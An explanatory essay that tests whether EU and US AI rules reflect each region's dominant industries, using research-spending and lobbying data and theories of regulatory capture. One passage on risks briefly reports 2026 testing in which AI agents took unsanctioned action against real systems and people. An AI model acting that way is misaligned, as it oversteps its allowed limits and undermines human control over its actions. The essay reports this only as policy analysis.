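# Does AI regulation shaped by a region's dominant industries fit the risks of general-purpose AI?

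## What is being claimed, and how can it be tested?

AI regulation consists of the laws, orders and official guidance that governments use to control how companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Most of it is only a few years old. The European Union's AI Act, the first comprehensive AI law, entered into force in August 2024. The United States has taken a more scattered approach. The law firm White & Case describes it as a mix of White House executive orders, federal and state initiatives, and action by existing agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices.

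One explanation for the difference between European and American AI rules is that lawmakers write rules that suit the industries their region already depends on. Europe has large companies whose products need official approval before sale, such as drugs and medical devices. Those companies are used to technical files and inspections, so an AI law with similar requirements adds little that is new to them. America has the large technology companies, which prefer light rules and get them. If that is right, neither set of rules necessarily fits the risks of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, which can do many different tasks and go into many different products.

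The claim seems to have no founding text, but several writers make parts of it. Chhangani and Kumar (2025), in *What drives the divide in transatlantic AI strategy?*, name economic structure as one of three causes, alongside regulatory philosophy and geopolitical position. Xiaotong Sun, a doctoral researcher, gives a similar list (values, tech ecosystems and governing institutions) in the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* (2026), but emphasizes Europe's small firms and start-ups rather than its life-sciences industry. Scott (2026), in *Navigating the European Union's AI and health data framework*, finds that EU obligations on AI and health data mirror existing rules for drugs and medical devices. This supports the view that life sciences shaped EU rules, but does not show that drug companies asked for the similarity.

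The closest thing to a direct rebuttal is an older think-tank paper, *Empires of Exceptionalism* by Lee-Makiyama and Lozano. They agree that the AI Act is closely tailored to Europe, and even that slowing the global AI race helps European exporters. But the needs they stress are mostly political, arising from Europe's history of authoritarian government and the risk that member states would otherwise have regulated AI separately. They reject the idea that economic structure alone explains why an AI bill failed in California while the EU's law passed.

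### Three links

Almost any AI law suits somebody, so the loose version of the claim is hard to test. It helps to split it into three links:

1. Economic base: the jurisdiction has a dominant industry, judged by output, research spending, exports or jobs.
2. Influence: that industry shaped the AI rules.
3. Coverage: the resulting rules miss the risks of the most capable models, or cover them.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold. Even the economic base is hard to identify, because the four measures may pick out different industries. AI complicates this further, because counts of AI models show where the models are built but not which industries each economy depends on. Chhangani and Kumar count about forty large foundation models (roughly, another name for general-purpose models) produced in the US in 2025, around fifteen in China and about three in the EU.

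Influence is harder to establish, because a rule can suit an industry that had no part in shaping it. Kaminski and Selbst (2026) describe the AI Act as built at its core on Europe's product-safety regime, with later provisions on general-purpose AI that depart from it. Officials may have chosen that structure because they already knew it, not because industry wanted it. Lobbying records show only that an industry tried to influence a rule. Stronger evidence would be a change to a draft that followed an industry's request and that nobody else had asked for. Tallberg (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, found that business favoured lax rules more than other groups did, and that its support was stronger in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors, but these are preferences, not outcomes. Wachter, in *Loopholes in EU AI Regulation*, goes further and attributes the Act's weak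 oversight and broad exceptions to lobbying.

A gap in the law is not, by itself, a sign of industry power, because lawmakers free of any lobbying might also overlook the worst risks. An industry might also shape a rule that still covers them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined places that host no frontier AI developer, from Kenya to Switzerland, and counted the EU as one of the twenty. Outside the EU, none of them imposes a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. Anyone who blames Silicon Valley for the same gap in American law has to explain why it is so common in economies that have little in common with each other.

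The test can also become circular, because someone who already believes that technology companies wrote the American rules will tend to read those rules as weak. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) avoids a related mistake by leaving economic context out of the policy score, so that a country earns no credit merely for having more computing power or a larger economy. It makes sense here, too, to grade the rules before considering the region's dominant industries.

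### Who writes the rules

To find an industry's influence on a law, one has to know where the industry could have exerted it. In the EU, the European Commission, the executive, drafts and proposes laws. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, then amend the draft and must agree on a common text. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Parliament and Council reached a provisional deal in December 2023. ChatGPT was released between those dates, and according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024), it caught European policymakers off guard and led to significant changes in the text. The Commission also enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems.

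In the US, Congress passes federal statutes, which the president can sign or veto, and federal agencies apply them. The president can also direct the agencies by executive order, which can be issued and revoked quickly. Joe Biden issued his main order on AI in October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. States also pass laws, and the federal government has tried to displace their AI laws, which lawyers call preemption. Sun is uncertain whether the executive order on preemption will hold up constitutionally.

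California matters more than any other state, since Lee-Makiyama and Lozano place 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies there. It is also an awkward case for the claim. Both chambers of its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill imposing safety duties on developers of the largest models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The veto could be cited as evidence for the economic explanation, and the two votes as evidence against it. The bill's opponents also included leading Democrats in Congress and companies outside Silicon Valley. A year later California enacted SB 53, a different law on the same kind of model. Testing the influence link requires examining each decision separately to see whether local industry shaped it, and how much.

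### General-purpose models and frontier models

The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model as one "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", which other companies can integrate into a variety of systems and applications. The definition excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A model is one part of a finished product such as a chatbot, which is a system that combines a general-purpose model with an interface. In practice, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps on numbers in the format computers use for decimals.

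A frontier model is a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks, whose capabilities are at or near the highest of its time. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Lawmakers need something they can measure, so they have settled for the amount of computation used in training. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm from the most advanced models, if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission is now reviewing that threshold. SB 53 sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10^26.

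The two thresholds differ by a factor of ten, so a model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train would fall into the EU's strictest class but would not count as a frontier model in California. Both thresholds measure the computation used in training, although a model's danger depends on what it can do. Schwab and colleagues estimate that Mistral AI, the French developer, falls below California's threshold, and on that basis they class the EU as hosting no frontier developer.

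### Rules about uses and rules about models

A use-based rule applies to an AI system because of what the system is for. The AI Act usually goes by the system's "intended purpose", which is the use its provider specifies in the instructions, marketing and technical documents. For example, the European Commission's *Employment* page lists AI for recruiting or selecting people as a high-risk use, and an automated tool that matches and ranks job applicants falls within it.

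A model-level rule applies to the developer of a general-purpose model, however the model is later used. The standard example is Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering.

Suppose the same model powers a CV-ranking tool and a general assistant. The use-based rule on hiring applies to the company that sells the CV tool. But if somebody asks the assistant how to make a virus more dangerous, a rule based on intended purpose hardly applies, because no company intended that use. Only the developer could have tested for the ability before release or trained the model to refuse. The general reason, according to Schwab and colleagues, is that training fixes a model's capabilities, every system built on the model inherits them,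 and no single application reveals them all.

Lee-Makiyama and Lozano dispute the need for model-level law, arguing that existing criminal law already covers practically every risk people have identified. Building a nuclear bomb, for example, is illegal whether or not the builder consults ChatGPT, and the main obstacle is getting the fissile material. That is a fair point about nuclear weapons, but it is much weaker for cyberattacks, where working code may be most of what the attacker needs. Criminal law also mostly acts after harm has occurred, and Schwab and colleagues find the same problem with bans on what people do with AI, as opposed to limits on what a model can do. That delay may be tolerable for fraud, but it plainly is not for an engineered epidemic.

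Use-based and model-level rules do not divide neatly between Europe and the US, because how a region is classified depends on which law is examined and in which year. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI laws, classifies the US as regulating the technology itself, because it uses Biden's executive order as the American example, and classifies the EU as a hybrid of both approaches. Sun, writing after that order was revoked, finds a use-based philosophy in both state and federal initiatives in the US.

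### The risks at issue

Four risks matter most for the coverage link, because they come from what the most capable models can do and not from any one product:

- Help with biological or chemical weapons, where a model gives people abilities they would otherwise lack.
- Cyberattacks, where a model finds and exploits flaws in software, or lets unskilled attackers do so.
- Loss of human control, where people can no longer reliably correct, interrupt or shut down an AI system.
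- Large-scale manipulation, where AI shifts the beliefs or behaviour of many people by deceptive or hidden means.

Loss of control used to sound the most speculative of the four risks, but in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, and two frontier developers each published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during testing. Schwab and colleagues report that the Institute recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. Manipulation fits the group least well, since it can also depend on how a system is used, and the AI Act bans certain manipulative practices.

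This list leaves out many serious harms, such as biased hiring and wrongly refused loans. Use-based rules may handle those well. A region's law could therefore handle ordinary harms well but the listed ones poorly, and the claim is only about the listed ones.

### The coverage test

A rule covers a risk if it binds the party able to reduce that risk and applies at the right time, and if someone can check compliance and enforce it. This test gives four questions to ask of every jurisdiction.

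To address the risks above, a rule usually has to bind the developer. A duty on the hospital or employer that buys an AI tool doesn't limit what the underlying model can do, and official guidance is not binding.

At what stage does the regulation apply? A duty can take effect during development, before release, while the model is in use, or only after something has gone wrong. The agents that misbehaved in July did so during testing, when a duty that began at release would not yet have applied.

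A test of whether a law fits has to specify the risks, because a law can cover the right company but address the wrong risks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has chapters on transparency and copyright that concern every provider, but its safety and security chapter concerns only providers of models with systemic risk. A developer outside that class could meet all its duties under the code without being asked whether its model could help someone make weapons.

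The EU now has considerable formal powers over general-purpose AI models. The AI Office may evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to it, including its source code (European Commission, *Article 92*). The Commission may also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model (European Commission, *Article 93*). These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, along with fines that can reach 3% of a company's global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

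Regulators need people to do the checking as well as legal power. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the EU's evaluation unit has 36 staff. Elsewhere the problem tends to be a lack of power. Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the evaluation bodies in the twenty jurisdictions they studied have the power to act on what they find.

In the US, the power to stop a model may come from outside AI law. A commentary first published in Observer describes suspensions of access to two frontier models, Mythos and Fable, in mid-2026. It argues that the government can use export controls, national security reviews and executive memoranda to cut off a model without any new statute. The piece appears on a company's blog and is weak evidence for the details, but it is reason enough not to assume that a stop power doesn't exist just because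 an AI statute lacks one.

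## Which industries dominate the EU and US economies, and which lobby most on AI?

Europe's largest corporate spender on research is the car industry, and American companies lead the world in both health research and software. This fits poorly with the usual claim that life sciences dominate in Europe and software in the US. Drug makers spend more on lobbying in Washington than any other industry, while the biggest spender in Brussels is the technology sector, where five American companies account for more than half of the money in the largest budgets. That is nearly the reverse of what one would expect if each region's typical industry dominated its politics, though an industry may lobby hard on issues unrelated to AI.

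### Research spending

The European Commission's *2025 Industrial Research & Development Investment Scoreboard* uses company accounts for 2024. It covers the 2,000 companies that spend most on research and development worldwide and, in a separate list, the top 800 in the EU. The Commission assigns each company to the place where it has its headquarters. The EU companies spent €233.8 billion, and the 2,000 companies worldwide spent €1,446.2 billion.

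In the EU, cars came first, health second and computer hardware third. The table's EU sector shares come from the previous edition, as reported by EUbusiness, and its world shares come from the latest, so the two columns are a year apart.

| Sector | Share of EU companies' research spending, 2023 | Share of the top 2,000 companies' research spending, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 34.2% | 13.6% |
| Health | 19.3% | 19.9% |
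| Computer and communications hardware | 14.0% | 22.0% |
| Software | 7.8% | 24.9% |

The car industry's share of EU research spending has probably risen a little since 2023. Science|Business reports that European car makers spent €87 billion on research in 2024, about 37% of the EU total.

Health research, roughly what people mean by life sciences, takes almost the same share of research spending in the EU as it does worldwide, so by this measure Europe does not specialize in life sciences. It specializes in cars, and its low spending on software sets it apart almost as much.

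High-tech industry, mainly software and computer services, and drugs and biotechnology, accounts for 85% of private research spending in the US, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025). In the EU, about half comes from mid-tech industry, such as car making. The five companies that spend most on research worldwide are Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple. Science|Business puts their combined share of the global total at around 15%, which would be about €217 billion, slightly less than all 800 EU companies spent together.

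The US also has the larger life-sciences industry. US companies led in health research in the previous edition of the European Commission's Scoreboard, and The Brussels Times' *EU firms boost R&D spending in energy, health, defence* describes them as dominant in the latest one. EU companies' spending on health research works out at about €48 billion in 2023. Leading EU health companies then raised their spending by 13%, much faster than companies elsewhere (ERA Portal Austria, 2026). Even after that increase, they would account for less than a fifth of the roughly €288 billion that the world's top companies spent on health research in 2024.

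Part of the reason is that the EU figure excludes four of Europe's best-known drug companies. Roche and Novartis are Swiss, and AstraZeneca and GSK are British. Including them would make European life sciences look much stronger, but their home governments have no vote on EU law.

Two points support the claim. First, small companies may matter more to politicians than their spending implies, and 74 of the 99 small and medium-sized companies in the EU's top 800 work in health, according to EUbusiness. Second, the claim doesn't depend on life sciences, which is only the usual example. Cars also need official approval before sale in Europe, and cars and health together made up 53.5% of EU companies' research spending in 2023, compared with 33.5% worldwide in 2024. These figures support the claim if it means that Europe depends unusually heavily on makers of regulated products.

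The argument is harder to fix for the US, where drug companies also need approval from the Food and Drug Administration before they can sell a new medicine. So the US has two leading research industries, one used to heavy regulation and one not, and we can't tell from the size of its industries which one's rules AI law would come to resemble.

The EU's economic base is also concentrated in three member states. Germany, France and the Netherlands host half of the EU's top research investors, and those investors account for 73% of private research spending in the EU, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service.

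Research spending is only one of the four measures in the first link, and it overstates the dominance of industries such as drugs and software, which spend an unusually large share of their revenue on research. Counting jobs would probably put cars further ahead in Europe. Counting exports might bring drugs closer to cars, or even put drugs first, which would partly support the life-sciences version.

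### Lobbying in Washington

Federal law requires organizations that lobby the US government to report what they spend, and OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics, adds up the reports by industry. Makers of drugs and health products spent a record $457.3 million in 2025, according to OpenSecrets' *Drug companies involved in TrumpRx boosted lobbying by 23%* (2026). In the first nine months of that year, the three industries that spent the most were drugs and health products ($341.3 million), electronics ($226.3 million), and securities and investments ($136.4 million), according to OpenSecrets' *As lobbying revenue grows at record pace* (2025). The drug industry has outspent every other industry in all but one quarter since 2010, according to The Fulcrum's *Pharma Industry and Ballard Partners Dominate the Lobbying Space*.

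Electronics is not quite the same as Big Tech, so the electronics total may leave out Meta, Amazon and Alphabet. Together they spent about $57 million on lobbying in 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Adding that full-year amount to the nine-month electronics total would still leave drug makers about $58 million ahead. But the company that spent the most in any industry was Meta, at $26.29 million. PhRMA, the drug makers' main trade group, spent $38.2 million.

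The companies that build frontier models spend much less than this, but their lobbying budgets are growing fast. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). That was nearly 60% more than a year earlier and 22% more than in the previous quarter. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter. The drug and health-products industry spent $131 million in the first quarter.

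Of the two frontier developers in that group, Anthropic has increased its lobbying spending faster. It spent $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, up from $360,000 a year earlier, while OpenAI's spending rose from $560,000 to $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Axios links Anthropic's lobbying to its dispute with the Pentagon over acceptable uses of its technology in classified work, so some of the increase probably went to lobbying on military use rather than general AI law.

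The same caution applies much more strongly to drug makers, whose lobbying in 2025 centred on prices. OpenSecrets found that 13 of the 17 companies in TrumpRx, a White House programme for discounted medicines, lobbied on a House bill that would give pills four more years before Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, can negotiate their price. Those companies cited that bill and its Senate counterpart 117 times in their quarterly reports. The drug industry's huge lobbying total is therefore very weak evidence that it has tried to shape AI rules.

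A few counts try to isolate spending on AI lobbying. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google leading, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. In the first quarter of 2026 the figure passed $53 million, up 36% on a year earlier, and more than 100 organizations hired lobbyists on AI for the first time, according to Oprysko's (2026) *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*. These sums must be estimates, because federal reports don't show how a client's spending was divided among issues such as AI, taxes and trade.

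Counting lobbyists avoids that problem, but a single mention of AI is enough to put someone in the count. According to Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*, more than 3,500 lobbyists, a quarter of those working at the federal level, reported working on AI at least once in 2025. The breakdown by industry is still the most direct answer available for the US. About 200 software and services companies accounted for 30% of these lobbyists. That makes technology the largest group, which fits the claim, but most AI lobbyists worked for clients in health care, media, finance, manufacturing, defence and other industries.

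### Lobbying in Brussels

The EU institutions keep a Transparency Register in which companies and trade associations declare their annual lobbying budgets. Two groups that campaign against corporate influence have ranked these budgets, first in Corporate Europe Observatory's *The EU's lobby league table* (2025) and then in LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026). Their commentary is openly hostile to business, but the figures are the ones the companies declared.

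The 2026 ranking covers the 173 companies and associations that plausibly declare €1 million or more in lobbying spending, for a total of €381.75 million a year. Technology comes first at €73 million, followed by finance at €66.75 million, energy at €52 million, and chemicals and agribusiness at €46.5 million. LobbyControl gives no total for drugs or cars. Subtracting the four sectors above and the general business associations leaves about €110 million for all other industries, including drugs and cars.

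In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory named drugs among the six sectors with the highest declared lobbying spending, though last in its list. Some of the drug industry is also counted under other sectors. Bayer, for example, makes medicines as well as pesticides but is classed under chemicals. Technology still leads however companies are classified. The ten largest tech spenders together outspend the top ten in drugs, finance and cars, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*.

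Much of the tech sector's lobbying money comes from American companies. LobbyControl's figures include at least €10 million for Meta, €9 million for Amazon, €8 million for Apple, €7 million for Microsoft and €4.5 million for Qualcomm. These add up to €38.5 million, or about 53% of the sector's €73 million, before counting Google or any other American company. Two associations for American business, the US Chamber of Commerce and the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU, together declare another €4.5 million, which LobbyControl counts under general business rather than technology.

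A wider count that includes smaller budgets puts the digital industry's lobbying total at €151 million a year, up from €97 million in 2021 and €113 million in 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). The five American companies would make up about a quarter of that total. The full American share must be higher, since the five are only the largest companies.

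The record lobbying budgets of 2025 and 2026 came too late to explain the original text of the AI Act. A rough reconstruction from LobbyControl's reported increases puts the five American companies' declared spending in 2020 at about €14 million, or 31% of the largest tech spenders' total of about €46 million. They were already a large presence when the Commission was preparing its proposal, but a much smaller one than today. The later spending may bear more on changes to the Act since then. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*, notes that the increase coincided with growing pressure from the US government on the Commission to change its platform and AI rules.

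Europe's own industries also lobby heavily. The European Chemical Industry Council has the largest single declared budget in the EU, at €12.29 million. The technology industry as a whole spends the most in Brussels, and the most obvious explanation is that EU law threatens it most. If so, an industry that is comfortable with the rules has little reason to lobby, and a small budget might even be a sign of satisfaction. That makes it hard to use lobbying totals to test whether rules suit local industry.

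### What the records leave out

The most serious omission is each company's position. OpenSecrets points out that federal reports don't show whether a company supported or opposed a bill. The Project On Government Oversight quotes Brendan Steinhauser, head of the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, who said of AI policy that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But it also notes in the same article that some companies favour more oversight. If so, companies may have spent some of the $7.5 million lobbying against each other, and the total shows how much the subject matters to them but not what they asked for.

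Figures for lobbying spending in Brussels are rough. Companies declare their budgets in bands, such as €100,000 to €199,999, and LobbyControl uses the bottom of each band, which lowers its totals. The register is also voluntary and has no effective fines for bad data. When the two groups complained about suspicious entries from the 2025 ranking, the resulting corrections came to €47.7 million. Only €2.45 million of this was added spending, and the rest was reductions and deleted entries. The corrections suggest that careless overstatement is at least as big a problem as under-reporting, which the groups suspect is common.

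Since September 2021, think tanks and other bodies that call themselves non-commercial have had to declare their whole budget and main funders instead of a lobbying budget. A technology company can therefore pay for a think tank that argues its case, and the cost will not appear in the tech sector's lobbying total. LobbyControl says the Center for Data Innovation, which it describes as funded by Big Tech, attacked EU fines on American companies.

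The register is also an unreliable guide to nationality. Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear* shows that it lists Google as Irish and the Chinese car maker BYD as Dutch, so anyone who sorts entries by registered country will undercount American lobbying. Lobbying budgets also don't measure access, such as model providers' privileged role in drafting the EU's code of practice.

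American records also have gaps. Legis1 explains that trackers get different totals from the same filings because organizations amend them, and because an organization with both in-house staff and outside firms can appear in more than one way. The figures also can't be compared directly with European ones, because the EU register defines lobbying very broadly, including indirect work such as commissioning studies.

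Federal reports leave out lobbying of state governments, as Fortune (2026) notes, and this is probably the most important gap for AI. The main American law on frontier models comes from California, and a company could have spent heavily lobbying there on SB 1047 or SB 53 without any of that spending appearing in the federal totals above. Those totals also exclude election spending, including the more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors have given to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

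## How could an economic base shape AI rules?

An industry's interests could get into the text of a law in several ways, some of which need no lobbying, and each should leave different traces in the rules. Lobbying totals don't show how this happens.

### Few companies, many citizens

The best-known account comes from George Stigler, a Chicago economist, who argued in 1971 that industries acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Coglianese explains that Stigler was attacking what he called the "idealistic view" that regulation serves the public. A company stands to gain or lose far more from a rule than any single citizen does, so companies invest in influence while citizens, according to *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive*, fail to coordinate against them.

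In an invented example, a country considers making developers test their models for dangerous abilities. The tests would cost ten home companies €10 million each a year, or €100 million in total. They would prevent €4 of expected harm a year for each of 50 million citizens, or €200 million in total. The country would gain €100 million a year overall, yet the rule may well fail. Each company could sensibly spend up to €10 million to stop it, while hardly anybody writes to a politician over €4.

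Now suppose nine of the ten companies are foreign. The total cost is the same, but €90 million of it falls on companies whose owners and staff mostly vote elsewhere. The home country pays €10 million for a €200 million benefit. The one home company might support the rule if the burden on its rivals would bring it more than €10 million in extra profit. The rule would probably pass, though the models and the risks are the same as before.

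The rule might pass even if it were a bad one. If the tests saved each citizen only €1, they would cost €100 million worldwide and save €50 million, but the home country would still have a net gain of €40 million.

The foreign companies could spend heavily too, as American companies do in Brussels, but Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, gives a reason why their money may buy less influence. He traces an industry's political power to four things: how many votes it and its suppliers account for, how sympathetic the public is, how much money it has, and whether its votes are in places that matter under the electoral rules. A foreign company may have only the money. It can still threaten to withhold its product from local customers, which I left out of my invented figures.

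If Stigler was right, Europe should be strict with model developers, most of which are American, and gentle with its own car and drug makers. It should also soften its rules for model developers once it has one of its own. Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, revised the theory in 1976. In his version, a politician needs some support from both sides, so an industry seldom gets everything it wants, and diluted rules should be more common than no rules. This is more realistic but harder to refute, because a weak rule and a strict rule with a few exceptions both fit the theory.

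Callander also argues that lawmakers learn what a technology does only as people use it, and by then the industry has grown and can resist them. He points to the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 US elections. If he is right, AI rules will be strictest early on and weaken as the industry grows.

### What only the companies know

A regulator needs to know what a model can do in order to limit it, and the developer usually knows first. AI policy experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) gave GPT-4 as an example, because OpenAI published less about it than about earlier models. They also worried that companies' own published safety policies become the starting point for regulation. One interviewee said that industry accounted for 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission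 members held in 2023.

If companies influence rules mainly through the information they supply, the rules should resemble what leading developers already do, with gaps where companies have measured or disclosed little. EU and US regulators both depend on American developers for facts about their models, so their rules on models should be similar. Stigler's theory suggests that they should differ. Governments that employ their own testers should depend less on companies.

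### Legal forms that already exist

Even if officials built the AI Act on product-safety law simply because they knew it, industry may have influenced the Act indirectly by shaping the older law decades ago.

An AI law written this way should reuse familiar instruments even where they fit badly and nobody asked for them. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) reports a criticism by the legal scholars Almada and Radu that the AI Act is meant to protect fundamental rights but relies on product-safety law, a much more limited tool. The final text can't show whether a legal form was inherited or the result of lobbying, but the drafting history might. An inherited form should appear in the first draft, while many of the changes that lobbyists win should appear later. Companies can also lobby before the first draft, and consultation responses like those Tallberg studied are one of the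 few records of it.

### Costs that fall abroad

Governments may also care about which companies have to adjust to new rules. The American political scientist Daniel Drezner argued in *All Politics Is Global* (2007) that governments push for international standards close to their own so that other countries' companies bear the cost of adjusting. An AI law modelled on product-safety rules costs a European maker of medical devices fairly little because it already keeps technical files, while a software company that has never kept them has to start from nothing.

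How easily a company adjusts to EU AI rules depends more on its industry than on its continent. American drug and device makers are used to the Food and Drug Administration and would adjust about as easily as European ones, while a Paris software start-up would struggle as much as one in Texas. Adjustment costs can explain why EU rules are easier on regulated industries, but that doesn't make the rules simply a way to favour Europeans.

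Sometimes a government can shift these costs abroad without a treaty. Anu Bradford, a law professor, named this the Brussels effect. Companies that sell in the EU find it cheaper to meet the EU's strict standard everywhere than to make two versions of a product. Apple moved its iPhones to USB-C connectors worldwide after the EU required them. The effect depends on a large market that companies can't easily leave, a capable regulator, stricter rules than elsewhere, and a product that is expensive to make in separate versions. Other governments may also copy the EU's law, as several did with its data protection regulation.

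The Brussels effect matters to the economic explanation because, if EU rules didn't spread abroad, strict rules could leave European companies with costs that their rivals avoid outside Europe. In August 2022, before ChatGPT, Siegmann and Anderljung wrote in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that the effect was likely for parts of the AI Act, mainly for some high-risk systems, such as medical devices and some tools for managing workers. High-risk systems as a whole made up an estimated 5–15% of the EU's AI market. They thought the effect might extend to foundation models too.

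Later writers are more doubtful about the Brussels effect. Crum argues that the risks of AI are too uncertain, and the Act too procedural and open-ended, for other countries simply to adopt it. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, think governments have too much at stake to let another country set their rules. They note that Apple and Meta withheld their latest AI models from Europe, citing its unpredictable regulation. Two companies are thin evidence about the whole market, but the Brussels effect depends on companies releasing their products in Europe.

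### Playing governments against each other

Lancieri and colleagues also describe how companies can take advantage of differences between countries' laws. In their model, once a government regulates, companies comply, withdraw, or move the regulated activity somewhere laxer while still selling to the original market. The government can then tolerate the move or extend its law to conduct abroad. Google, for instance, scanned books in the United States, where copyright law has a fair-use defence, and then offered the service in Europe.

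Companies can share the gains with the country that hosts them. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Ireland, where technology companies brought well-paid jobs and exports. This encouraged the government to cut taxes and regulation further, while other EU countries bore much of the cost. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then matched Ireland's incentives.

Ireland's low taxes and light regulation attracted the industry, which then helped to preserve them. A correlation between a country's economic base and its AI rules could therefore mean that either one shaped the other, and only the order of events would show which.

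For AI, this should mean that companies threaten to leave or withhold products, and that rules weaken in several places at once. Threats to leave should also work better for software than for cars, because a company can move a training run more easily than a factory. The AI Act applies to providers outside the EU that sell into it, so they can't avoid it just by moving abroad, though Lancieri and colleagues doubt that EU copyright law reaches training done abroad. They illustrate their theory with examples but don't test it. They state that technology companies used the innovation race to press California's governor into vetoing SB 1047, but they don't rule out other reasons for the veto.

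### Explanations that leave industry out

The EU can legislate only where its treaties allow. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws for its internal market. Lawmakers have used the same power to regulate toys and machinery, and they would probably have written rules about placing products on the market whatever Europe's companies made. This legal basis explains the form of the law well, but it explains much less about how strict the law should be or why one sector gets an exception.

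Europe's rights tradition might explain the strictness of its rules. Bradford describes digital regulation as market-driven in the United States, state-driven in China and rights-driven in Europe. If she is right, Europe should restrict uses that threaten rights even when its own companies or police forces object. Her account is weaker on general-purpose models because, as Crum points out, her 2023 book on the subject doesn't mention ChatGPT or any other large language model.

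Public opinion could also matter, but surveys would have to show that people in different places want different things. Callander, following the economist Mancur Olson, would look at the strength of organised groups on each side instead of polls.

Governments may also regulate with rival powers in mind. This would explain why a country might have loose rules at home but tight export controls, even ones that hurt its own industry. In October 2022 the US restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China at a cost to its own chip makers, so the policy is hard to explain as a favour to them. But companies also use the rivalry to argue against regulation. Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that companies regularly tell policymakers to avoid regulation so that America can win an AI race with China. Officials who cite China may therefore be worried about China, repeating lobbyists' arguments,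 or both.

The most useful cases are those where the explanations predict different policies. Treaties and rights traditions hardly change from one year to the next, so they can't explain why a government reverses its position within months. If the reversal follows the rise of a domestic developer and matches what that developer asked for, industry influence is the better explanation. Public opinion is the better explanation if the reversal follows a surge of public attention, like the one after the release of ChatGPT.

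### What it takes to prove capture

Regulatory capture is a stronger charge than influence, and people make it too easily. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, a study of rule-making at the Food and Drug Administration, found that interest groups tended to allege capture when they hadn't got their way.

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) set a demanding standard for claims of capture. Anyone who alleges it has to offer an account of the public interest that critics could show to be wrong, then show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry. They also have to show that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. Showing that an industry benefits isn't enough, since the benefit could result from coincidence, a mistake or a rule that also serves the public.

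An AI law that benefits a region's dominant industries was not necessarily written for them. Stigler advised scholars to deduce a law's purpose from who gains by it. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's reply that any regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is virtually certain to find some. They also warn against relying on quotable documents. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created a federal railroad commission, because the commission would come to share the railroads' views. Scholars have cited his letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it shows only what he predicted.

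Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard may miss real cases. Even their best American example, airline regulation by the old Civil Aeronautics Board, doesn't fully meet it. The first requirement is especially hard to meet for AI. Engstrom (2013) argues that any claim of capture depends on knowing what the public interest would have required, and Wei and colleagues' interviewees named fourteen goals for regulating general-purpose AI.

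### Two studies of influence on AI rules

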